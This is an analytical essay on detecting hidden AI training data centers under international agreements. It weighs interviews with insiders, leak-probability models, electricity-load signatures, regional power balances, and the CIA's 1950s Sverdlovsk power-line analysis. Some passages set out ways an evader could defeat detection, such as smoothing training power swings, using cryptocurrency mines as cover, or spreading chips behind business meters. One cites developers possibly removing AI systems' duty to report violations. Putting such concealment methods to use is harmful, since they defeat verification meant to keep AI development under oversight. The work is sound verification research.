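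A government can coach its employees, have an official sit in on their interviews, or threaten their families. Refusing a private interview is not good evidence of guilt. Before the 2003 invasion, several Iraqi scientists would speak to UN inspectors only with a witness or a tape recorder present, yet Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on a narrow set of questions to protect legitimate secrets, but this also makes coaching easier.

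Better lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even 98% accuracy would not be enough for a search. If inspectors interviewed 10,000 people, 100 of whom lied, and the system was equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers, it would flag 98 liars and 198 honest people, so two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent.

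The appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims only that human sources can "add confidence" that there is no secret project. This seems about right for interviews. Consistent answers from many people with different jobs would be mildly reassuring, but a contradiction would be more useful because it would give inspectors something specific to follow up.

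### Specialists who drop out of public work

An intelligence service can look for people who have disappeared from public life before it tries to recruit or interview anyone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not where it was.

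The same approach could work for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that intelligence agencies identify the people and organizations most likely to do restricted work, then investigate them through informants and intercepted communications. Analysts could watch for experts who stop publishing, leave a company without taking a known job, or move to a town with no obvious employer for them. Several experts leaving at once would be more suspicious than one. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring researchers' employment, and both have the same lead author, Aaron Scher.

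Watching for experts who stop publishing works best in small professions. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there are perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. A state that wanted to defeat tracking devices built into chips might need such people. Machine-learning engineers are much more numerous, and many already work for companies that publish little, so it is less revealing when one of them stops publishing. Construction managers and electricians who specialize in data centers don't publish papers, but they might be better people to watch because they build the facilities being searched for.

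### How likely is a leak?

A simple model gives some idea of how the number of people involved affects secrecy. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it in t years is (1 − p)^(N×t). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×t)

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a closely related model to argue that the Moon landings could not have been a hoax, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. It estimated p from three real secrets, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per year, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program. The highest, 245 in a million per year, came from a scandal over unreliable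 forensic evidence at the FBI. The table applies these two values to the simple formula.

| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak, p = 4.09 in a million | Chance of a leak, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10% | 99.8% |

A project with 5,000 people would therefore have anywhere from a 10% to a 99.8% chance of leaking within five years. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating how likely any particular project is to leak, but the model is useful for comparing projects, since a larger staff clearly makes secrecy harder.

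Grimes deliberately used high figures for the number of people who knew, which lowers his estimate of p. For PRISM, the model counts all 30,000 NSA staff. If only 3,000 had known, the estimate would be ten times higher. The choice of cases biases the estimate in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. Including secrets that nobody has exposed would lower it, but nobody can count them. All three cases come from the United States, where a leaker can go to a free press and hope for a fair trial.

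Dimona gives another rough estimate of p. By Vanunu's account, about 150 of the center's 2,700 staff had access to the underground plant. If 150 people kept the secret for 20 years and the chance of a leak by then was 50%, p would be about 230 in a million, close to Grimes's highest figure. Staff turnover means that more than 150 people had known in total, which would lower p, and Dimona is another case that became famous because someone talked.

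People also do not leak independently, because they share the same managers, guards and beliefs about whether the project is justified. One leak may encourage others or lead to a crackdown that silences everyone. If half of all projects have Grimes's low value of p and half have the high one, the average chance of a leak among 5,000 people over five years is about 55%. Putting the average value of p into the formula instead gives 96%, because this leaves out the possibility that everyone in a project is unusually loyal.

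Secrets can also leak without becoming public. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about the forensic failures before the scandal became public. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, all vetted by the FBI, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The public learned of the project only in August 1945, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already told the Soviet Union a great deal, so counting public scandals would greatly overstate how well that secret was kept.

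Grimes's original equations allowed the probability that a secret had already leaked to fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this a few weeks later, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* used the corrected model. Both versions still use the probability of at least one leak in a year where they should use the average number of leaks. For 5,000 people and the higher p, this gives a 51% chance of exposure in the first year, compared with 71% from the simple formula. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about p.

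### Whether AI makes human sources more useful

Mulligan argues that AI will make human intelligence more valuable. As AI makes satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap, every major power will have it, and the remaining advantage will come from secrets that only a person can reach. These include information on computers with no outside connection, and an AI developer hiding a project would probably use such computers. A government could also flood its telephone network with fake calls, perhaps ten for every genuine one, but an agent inside the project could identify the real ones.

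The same technology makes agents harder to run. Cameras and drones can follow suspected intelligence officers around the clock, and security services can search old recordings to find out whom they met. Fabricators can get plausible reports from a language model, and can forge documents that once required an intelligence service's help. AI may also help to check sources, but it is unclear which side benefits more. Mulligan argues that each additional piece of human intelligence would be worth more, but accepts that the total supply could fall. Both could well apply to the search for a hidden data center.

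Automation also reduces the number of people who need to know about a secret project. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, describes a few senior researchers directing thousands of AI workers. The developer could monitor everything these workers did, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. It could also use AI to watch the remaining human staff for signs of disloyalty. The post calls such a project somewhat unlikely and acknowledges that its buildings and energy use would be hard to hide. One commenter adds that a developer could spread false leaks so that people would ignore a real one.

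In the simple model, cutting the staff from 5,000 to 200 lowers the five-year chance of a leak from 99.8% to 22% at the higher value of p. Much of that reduction may be impossible for a data center. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to build and maintain the site even if AI did all the engineering. They also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems doing that work to report violations, though a developer might remove that behavior.

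Automation would therefore mainly replace researchers and programmers, who know what a project is for. Builders and electricians would be harder to replace, and they know where the project is. But they may have finished their work years before the first secret training run, and a government that installed its chips in an existing data center might need very few such workers.

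## Recognising an AI data center by its electricity use

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 13 MW day and night, roughly as much as 12,000 US homes. Unless the site generates its own power, a utility supplies that electricity and keeps records of it. It is easy to tell from these records that something large is running, but much harder to tell that it is an AI data center, because many other customers use electricity in a similar way.

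### A flat load with fast swings

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the basic pattern as a high, continuous load with little difference between day and night. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day. AI chips are so expensive that their owners try to keep them busy all the time. Cooling adds some seasonal variation. A common measure of steadiness is the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A site that averages 95 MW and peaks at 100 MW has a load factor of 95%. Real sites can be less steady. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) cites a person involved in financing data centers who says that some are running only about 80% of the time.

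A large training run adds a much faster fluctuation in power use. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains it using production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Training repeats a short step in which every chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before any can continue. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall almost to idle while it communicates. Thousands of chips do this at once, so the whole building's load rises and falls with them. In the recordings, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. All the chips may also pause when the operator saves a copy of the model or when something breaks.

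An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs. Changes in their power use cancel out, so the site's total demand changes only over minutes or hours, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a device for smoothing training loads. AI sites that mainly answer users' requests are harder to recognize than training sites. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that answering requests may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers and so produce smaller swings in demand.

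Chip specifications give an estimate of how much a cluster's power draw can swing during training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's draw at 700 watts at full power and about 100 watts when idle. With power supplies that are 90% efficient, the 600-watt difference becomes 667 watts per chip drawn from the grid. For 100,000 chips that is 66.7 MW, about half of their total draw of 130 MW. *EasyRider* gives a higher estimate, a possible drop of 80–95% of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second. An executive who works on power systems for data centers told Malik that half of a one-gigawatt site's load can come and go every few seconds.

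The best public measurement is much lower. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes how a power line failed in July 2025 and engineers at the US utility Dominion Energy then noticed the load on another line swinging by 10–15 MW. They traced the swings to a 100 MW data center, so the swings were only 10–15% of the site's rated capacity. Perhaps the site was running several jobs at once or already had some smoothing equipment. The higher figures also come partly from people who design or sell such equipment, so 10–15% may be nearer to what an analyst would see at a typical site, although it was measured at only one.

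The Dominion engineers at first thought the swings meant the grid was unstable. Older records showed that the data center had been producing the same 0.4 Hz cycle before the line failed, and the failure had only pushed more of it onto one line. If the utility that served the site could misread the pattern, so could a foreign analyst with a short sample of stolen data.

The pattern also kept changing. When the site opened in the summer of 2024, its main cycle was 0.7 Hz. The most common cycle over the following year was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after nearly a year. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, identify the site as an AI training load and report that its behavior can change completely every few days. They wrote software to detect these changes automatically. In a three-hour test, it marked the start and end of all five bursts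 of a faster fluctuation, with no false alarms in the quiet periods. The software does not identify the cause of the changes it detects.

Analysts have no single "fingerprint" to search for and few examples to learn from. Engineers at a question-and-answer session held by NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, said load records from real data centers were very hard to obtain. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave electrically. They found evidence for 33 combinations of model type and behavior type, but for 25 of these the evidence included no electrical measurements. The US government could fill part of this gap by asking American companies for recordings, but data centers in another country may use different chips and training methods.

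### Operators are removing the swings

Even honest operators have reasons to smooth their loads. Malik reports that the swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling equipment. Grid operators have also started to set limits, and Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) list several in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has proposed that loads must not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. American Transmission Company, in the Midwest, would allow 25 MW. If 100,000 H100s produced the calculated swing of 66.7 MW, their operator would have to remove 85% of it to meet the Texas limit.

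While chips wait for each other, operators can keep them busy with meaningless calculations. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this and slows training by less than 5%. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips can also hold their power above a set minimum. In a simulation, setting that minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries in the server racks waste less energy but cost more to install. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) includes a test in which smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster.

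A government hiding a data center could easily accept 10% more energy use. Regular swings are good evidence of training, but their absence is therefore very weak evidence against it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly describes telling what chips are doing from their power use as "likely difficult" when a state is trying to mislead inspectors, even at declared sites, where they have much better access.

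### Where the load can be measured

What an analyst can see depends mostly on how often someone measures the load.

| Measuring point | Typical interval | What it could show | Access without the utility's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Monthly | Size, and steadiness over the year | Only through a source or a hacked system |
| Smart meters | 15 minutes to an hour | Daily pattern, date when the load appeared | Same |
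| Substation control systems | One to several seconds | Slow training swings, mixed with other customers' loads | Same |
| Phasor measurement units | 30–60 times a second | Training swings up to about 2 Hz | Same |
| Waveform recorders | Hundreds or thousands of times a second | Very fast oscillations | Same, and the files are large |
| A spy service's own sensors | Many times a second | Sudden large losses of load, perhaps swings at a nearby site | Yes, if the service can place them |
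| Equipment orders | Months or years before opening | Planned capacity and timing | Often, if the supplier is abroad |

A load that fluctuates at 0.4 Hz goes through 360 cycles in 15 minutes, so a smart meter that records only 15-minute averages will show a flat line. Bills and ordinary meter data can therefore reveal a large, steady customer but not a training run.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs), the instruments that Dominion used, take precisely timed readings of voltage and current. They are well suited to the slower training swings but can misreport faster oscillations. In October 2024, a PMU at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas showed a 25 MW oscillation at about 7.5 Hz. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a faster recorder at the same place showed that it was really 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU reported only 30 times a second, too slowly to follow a 23 Hz cycle, and its filters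 had removed half of the signal. An analyst comparing the two records might have thought that they came from different sites.

Most of these instruments belong to the utility, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign service could also measure the grid with its own devices. Researchers already monitor grid frequency with sensors plugged into ordinary wall outlets, and the service could do the same from an embassy or a rented apartment. But a data center's signal fades quickly with distance. At the Dominion site, the 10–15 MW swing spread across so many lines and transformers beyond the nearest major substation that it had no relevant effect at the nearest power plant. A sensor in the capital would be very unlikely to detect a data center of that size in another province.

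Sudden losses of load are easier to notice from far away. When the grid voltage dips, many data centers switch to batteries and then to backup generators, so their load disappears from the grid. About 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off this way on 10 July 2024, as did about 3,800 MW in the region run by the grid operator PJM on 22 July 2026. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that wide-area frequency monitoring can detect such events.

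An analyst with data from individual substations could check after each grid fault for unknown customers that dropped off along with the known data centers. This method would be unreliable. One Dominion site shed about 20% of its load after a deep voltage dip, but all of it after a milder dip that lasted slightly longer. Facilities also change their protection settings, and a factory or hospital with backup power might respond the same way.

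Equipment orders are available earlier than any of this evidence. A site that needs 100 MW has to buy large transformers, switchgear and cooling plant, often from a foreign company and sometimes years in advance. If the manufacturer is in the searching country or an allied one, investigators may be able to get its order records without spying. Transformers alone would not distinguish a data center from a smelter. An order that also included large battery systems for computers would be more suspicious, although the buyer could split it among front companies or use domestic suppliers.

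### Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other lookalikes

The hardest part of the search is separating AI data centers from other customers with continuous loads. The table shows which features might help.

| Customer | Why it looks similar | What might separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | Flat load, batteries, similar power supplies | No training swings |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Flat load, many identical machines | Often shuts down when electricity is expensive |
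| Aluminum smelter | Flat load, often hundreds of megawatts | Deliveries of ore and metal, a long operating history |
| Steelworks with an arc furnace | Large, fast swings | Irregular swings that follow batches of steel |
| Chip factory | Flat load, sensitive to voltage dips | Heavy use of water and chemicals |
| Cold store or large hospital | Runs day and night | Varies with the weather or working hours, usually smaller |

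Ordinary data centers have the electricity use most similar to that of AI data centers. If an AI site smooths the power swings from training, or never does large training runs, its load may be indistinguishable from that of a cloud data center of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (a 70% interval). Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low, because it left out many companies' private data centers and many sites in China.

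Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centers nearly as closely. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States in 2024, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough to run about 8 million H100s. The average is around 75 MW if the total covers every site, and the largest mines reach 500 MW. Mining machines don't have to wait for each other as training chips do, so a mine has no reason to produce the regular power cycle of a training run. But as the Texas example shows, mines can produce large oscillations for other reasons, such as badly adjusted power electronics. A mine is also a convenient cover story, because a visitor would expect a mine to have racks of machines, large fans and a huge electricity bill.

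Steelworks are easier to distinguish from AI data centers if the data are detailed enough. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap metal with an electric current, also causes rapid changes in load. Mishra and colleagues found the effects of one in voltage data from a nearby data center. The furnace caused disturbances at many frequencies, whereas a training run tends to cause them at a few specific frequencies. In smart-meter data, both would just look like large customers.

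Many of the features in the last column have nothing to do with electricity. An analyst can rule out a smelter as a suspected AI data center by checking for ore deliveries, or for satellite photographs that show the smelter before AI data centers existed. This works unless the owner has put the chips on the smelter's grounds, where a few dozen extra megawatts might look like a new production line.

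### How authorities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest tested case, since police and utilities have spent years looking for hidden racks of machines. In 2019 police in the Chinese city of Zhenjiang seized about 4,000 mining computers after the local power company reported an unusual rise in electricity use. At roughly 1.3 kW each, the computers would have drawn about 5 MW, close to the draw of one of the 5,000-chip sites in Scher and Thiergart's example of an AI project spread across several sites. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the authorities had found 13,827 premises used for illegal mining since 2020, and put the national utility's losses at about $1.1 billion. The utility has been installing meters at local substations to detect suspicious electricity use.

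These searches had two advantages that a search for a hidden AI data center would often lack. The miners were stealing electricity, so the power going into an area was greater than the total on customers' bills. A data center that pays for its electricity doesn't leave that gap. The investigators were also working with the utility, which wanted its money back. In a state-run AI project, the utility would probably be helping to hide the site.

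China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how much electricity use can escape even a government with full access to its grid. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group that tracks Bitcoin mining, estimated that China's share of the world total fell to zero that summer but was back above 20% by September. That share probably drew more than 2,000 MW, enough for about 1.5 million H100s. The estimate relies on the internet addresses of miners, who can disguise where they are, and some local officials may have tolerated the mines. The load was also spread over many sites. Still, the episode suggests that thousands of small loads can stay hidden for months when their owners have a reason to be careful.

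Investigators can also find computers but misidentify their purpose. In July 2021 Ukraine's security service announced that it had closed an illegal cryptocurrency mine in the city of Vinnytsia and seized about 3,800 game consoles. Ukrainian journalists then reported that the consoles had been earning virtual money in a football video game. The local utility denied that anyone had stolen electricity there.

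The announcements give the number of mines authorities found. They generally leave out how many innocent premises the police searched and, inevitably, how many mines they missed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate an error rate to apply to AI data centers.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 2,000 continuous loads above 10 MW, and exactly one is a hidden AI data center. Suppose also that analysts have a test that flags 90% of hidden AI data centers and 5% of other loads. These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that a real test could achieve them.

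The test would flag about 100 of the 1,999 innocent sites. It would flag the hidden one nine times out of ten. The chance that any particular flagged site is the hidden one is therefore:

P = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 1,999) ≈ 0.9%

A flag is 18 times as likely at a hidden AI site as at an innocent one (0.90 ÷ 0.05), but innocent sites are 1,999 times as common. For half of the flagged sites to be hidden AI sites, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.045%, or one innocent site in 2,200.

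The test would still be useful, because it would cut the list from 2,000 sites to about 100, few enough for satellite analysts to examine one by one. But it would be a very poor basis for an accusation, because a government that demanded inspections of all 100 would be wrong at least 99 times and might still miss the site.

Identifying customers would improve the result more than a somewhat better test would. If analysts could confidently identify 1,800 of the 2,000 loads as smelters, hospitals and other ordinary customers, only 200 would be left to test. The same test would then produce about 10 false alarms, and about 8% of flags would be correct.

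Analysts could also look for the regular swings in load that training causes and ignore sites with flat loads. Suppose this test found only 30% of hidden sites, because most operators smooth their loads, but flagged just one innocent site in a thousand. A flag would then be right about 13% of the time. This narrower test is better if each check uses up one of a few permitted inspections, but if sites are easy to check, it makes sense to accept more false alarms.

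### Smaller and scattered sites

At 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s by the usual rounding, the size of a load does very little to identify a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses can all draw that much continuously. Pilz and Heim made no estimate for this size, but they put the number of data centers above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, so the number above 1 MW must fall between that estimate and their figure for larger ones. At 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100s, which is still above the strictest proposed limit, the search would also include many ordinary businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations. The United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial customers. If a million customers qualified and the test still had a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

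The 2023 counts are now well out of date, and the number of lookalikes above 10 MW has probably grown. Malik reports that NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, evaluated more than 33,000 MW of operating US data centers. At an average of 50 MW each, that would be about 660 sites in the US alone, near the middle of Pilz and Heim's range for the whole world. NERC also found that about three-quarters of the models used to predict how these data centers behave were inadequate, so the people responsible for the grid don't yet know what normal behavior looks like at many known sites.

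Owners who spread their chips across several sites may create another signal, because the power use of sites training one model together might rise and fall at the same time. A site with 5,000 H100s would produce a swing of at most 3.3 MW by the same calculation as before, which could be hard to distinguish from changes in its neighbors' loads. But if 20 substations showed the same small swing at the same moment, an analyst would have reason to suspect a connection.

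*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on a simulated grid with three AI data centers of 200–250 MW each. The method takes one reading a second from each substation, removes the slow changes and calculates how much of the remaining variation the sites share. The largest shared pattern should account for a third of that variation if the three sites are unrelated, and all of it if they are perfectly synchronized. In the simulation, it accounted for about 52% even in normal periods, because the cooling systems ran on similar cycles.

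The method flagged 52% of the time windows in which the sites were synchronized and 20.8% of the others. It caught only five of 13 separate episodes, mostly missing the short ones. Unsynchronized windows were much more common, so by these figures only about 28% of the flagged windows were actually synchronized. In the simulation, power rises when the chips communicate, which is the opposite of what Choukse and colleagues describe, but a method that looks for shared movement in power should work either way.

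These results come from three large data centers whose substations the analysts already knew. A search for unknown sites would have to compare every substation in a region, and many of their loads rise and fall together because of the weather or the working day. Distant sites might also exchange results less often, or at different times, which would weaken the signal.

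## Checking whether a region's electricity supply and demand add up

A power balance compares the electricity supplied to a region with all known uses and losses. If the region receives much more electricity than analysts can account for, their list may be missing a large customer. The method doesn't depend on how a load fluctuates, so an operator can't defeat it by smoothing the power swings from training. Its main weakness is that a hidden data center can use less electricity than the total error in the other estimates.

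### From generation to an unexplained remainder

An analyst starts with the output of every power plant in the region over some period, such as a month, and adds net imports from neighboring regions. The analyst then subtracts the energy that lines and transformers lose as heat, and the consumption of all known users, including declared data centers. With G for generation, M for net imports, L for losses and U for known uses, the unexplained remainder is:

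R = G + M − L − U

If the errors in these quantities are independent, the standard error of the remainder is:

σ(R) = √(σ(G)² + σ(M)² + σ(L)² + σ(U)²)

Because the errors are squared, the largest one dominates. Measuring power plants very precisely helps little if the analyst is guessing how much electricity factories use.

Grid operators routinely do a version of this calculation. ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports* give the "unaccounted-for energy" on the Texas grid for each year since 2002. In Massachusetts, the utility National Grid allows for losses by multiplying the use of customers on higher-voltage lines by 1.038 and everyone else's by 1.069, then compares the total with the energy supplied. California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, attributes such differences to meter errors, wrong assumptions about when customers use power, theft, and losses that differ from the estimate.

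These operators subtract all metered use, regardless of the customer. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, notes that such a balance finds only unbilled electricity, so a data center that pays for its power would again leave no gap. An intelligence service must instead subtract only the use of customers it has identified, so that a secret data center stays in the remainder even if it pays. The remainder will also include any ordinary customers the analysts failed to list, such as pumping stations and bakeries. A utility that cooperates could skip the balance and search its bills for large customers.

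The utility's balance is also much more accurate than that of a foreign analyst who has to infer industrial consumption from data such as steel output. Parshall cites an estimate that annual losses in Great Britain are uncertain by 0.15–0.3% of the electricity distributed, which would be 30–60 MW in a region that distributes an average of 20 gigawatts (GW).

### A 130 MW site in a 20 GW region

Suppose a foreign service draws up this balance for a region. The error on known uses is invented, but the other errors are close to British figures Parshall reports for meters and losses.

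| Item | Estimate (MW) | Standard error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and net imports | 20,000 | 100 (0.5%) |
| Losses | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Known uses | 18,600 | 370 (2%) |
| Unexplained remainder | 400 | about 390 |

The remainder is 400 MW, or 2% of supply, and errors in the statistics could account for all of it. If the region also had a secret 130 MW site, enough for 100,000 H100s, the remainder would be 530 MW. An analyst who saw either figure couldn't tell whether the site existed. A 1 GW site would raise the remainder to 1,400 MW, more than 3.5 times the standard error, which would be hard to dismiss as statistical error.

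In a larger region, even that site could go unnoticed. ERCOT (2026) reports that Texas customers used more than 488 million megawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 56 GW. Two percent of that average is 1.1 GW.

Comparing the same region over time can help, because if a statistical office overestimates factory consumption by the same amount every year, the error cancels out. A sudden rise of 130 MW might then be noticeable, but ordinary growth can hide it. Texas consumption rose by about 5.7% in 2025, an average increase of 3 GW, equivalent to 23 sites of 130 MW. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists 15.9 GW of new large loads with approved planning studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. An analyst would have to account for nearly all of these loads before calling any increase suspicious.

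Making the region smaller usually helps more. In an area with an average load of 500 MW, a 2% remainder is 10 MW, and a 130 MW site would be more than a quarter of the load. The analyst then needs to know how much power flows into that area, which the utility measures but rarely publishes. In the 1950s the CIA worked out these flows for parts of the Soviet Union, starting from a magazine photograph.

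### The Sverdlovsk photograph

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a power engineer at the CIA, showed his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals electricity grid. A diagram of power plants, transmission lines and substations covered the wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) that he persuaded Reeves to try to read the diagram anyway.

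The CIA wanted to know how much electricity reached three nuclear sites: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose was unknown. The enrichment plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and its output was proportional to the power it consumed. CIA economists were already trying to estimate the sites' consumption by subtracting ordinary uses from the total electricity the region generated, while Reeves was trying to trace the power through the lines. Managers doubted that either approach, or both together, would ever give reliable numbers.

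Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm because the arrangement of its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from that station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. Reeves could then identify the substation on the wall diagram, where its lines led to other plants. Dots on the wall diagram seemed to represent generators, and at two plants their number matched what a British delegation had counted during a 1957 visit.

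The edge of the photograph cut off some of the most important lines. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. He also found another copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, and inferred from it that the plant had its own 220-kilovolt substation. Cameras on balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union had photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines. One of these pictures showed that a major line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power was going to the nuclear sites.

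Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. The work took more than five months. In April 1959 he estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and that Kyshtym used 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. The site near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently used up to 100 MW.

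In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites. Analysis of the pictures indicated that Reeves's figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, well inside his margin, and that he had worked out the substations at Nizhnyaya Tura correctly. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the flight couldn't check that estimate. The U-2 check was also an inference, based on photographs of equipment rather than meter readings. In CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that interpreting a U-2 picture of a nuclear plant could take months.

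This impressive result is better evidence for tracing power lines than for subtraction. Lowenhaupt reports no separate estimate from the economists, and Reeves already had his answer when he joined them for another year of work on the sites' earlier consumption. The Verkh Neyvinsk plant was also very large for its region, using the equivalent of about 15% of the roughly 6,500 MW that a 1961 CIA photographic study estimated was available in the Urals. A 130 MW data center in a region with 20 GW of capacity would use 0.65% of it.

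Reeves also knew roughly where to look. The sites appeared on the diagram as large substations that no city needed, a useful clue for a search. According to the writer John D. Gresham, Lowenhaupt likewise picked reconnaissance targets in areas with new dams and more generating capacity than they seemed to need. But the electricity analysis did not show what the site near Nizhnyaya Tura was for. The CIA learned from the U-2 pictures that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

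According to Lowenhaupt, Verkh Neyvinsk used about half as much power as the US enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. That implies Oak Ridge drew about 2,000 MW in the late 1950s, enough to run 1.5 million H100s. The largest AI projects could leave a similar gap in a region's electricity accounts, but smaller ones would not.

### Finding small loads on a single feeder

Utilities have used power balances to look for much smaller loads. BC Hydro, the main utility in British Columbia, estimated that by 2011 cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 MW, or enough to power about 75,000 H100s. Parshall estimates that the theft was spread over perhaps 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The stolen energy equaled only about a seventh of what BC Hydro recorded as line losses and its own use.

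By December 2015 BC Hydro had 9,116 measurement points on its network, mostly on devices it already owned. It used them to compare the power entering each feeder, a line serving about 1,300 customers on average, with the total on those customers' meters. Electricity theft fell by more than 80%. Smart meters and other analysis probably caused most of the drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the feeder comparisons came late. The case shows that nearly 100 MW of scattered load can go unnoticed in a utility's figure for losses, and that a utility with enough meters can find much of it when the users don't pay.

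Parshall tested how small a change such a balance could reveal, using one-second meter readings from the California Institute of Technology's campus network. The target was 26 kW, the estimated load with cooling of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. With the metered loads subtracted, the remainder typically varied by about 4 or 5 kW, so 26 kW would stand out. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of around 20 kW. The calculation also treated any steady unmetered load as a constant, so a cluster that was already running would show up only when it stopped or restarted. No one seems to have tried this on an ordinary feeder with a thousand customers. Parshall says that AI produced the paper's appendices, which contain this test and the British Columbia calculations, so they deserve more checking than usual.

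The feeder balance does not reveal chips placed behind the meter of a large business, because the business pays for the power they use. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use at least five times as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster and could hide one this way. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed within two years would need about 131 such clusters. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need to make roughly 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, which is less than a tenth of the inspections that the US workplace-safety agency carries out. If they overlooked the chips half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

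This is more hopeful than Koopmanschap and Barten's view that the search stops working at small sizes, but it depends on the evader needing many sites. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. One or two clusters could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, and inspectors would then have to visit most of the 235,000 sites. Parshall also assumes that the government trusts the meters, so this is a method for a government to police its own territory. A foreign intelligence service would rarely have the data, let alone the right to inspect sites.

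### More computing power from each megawatt

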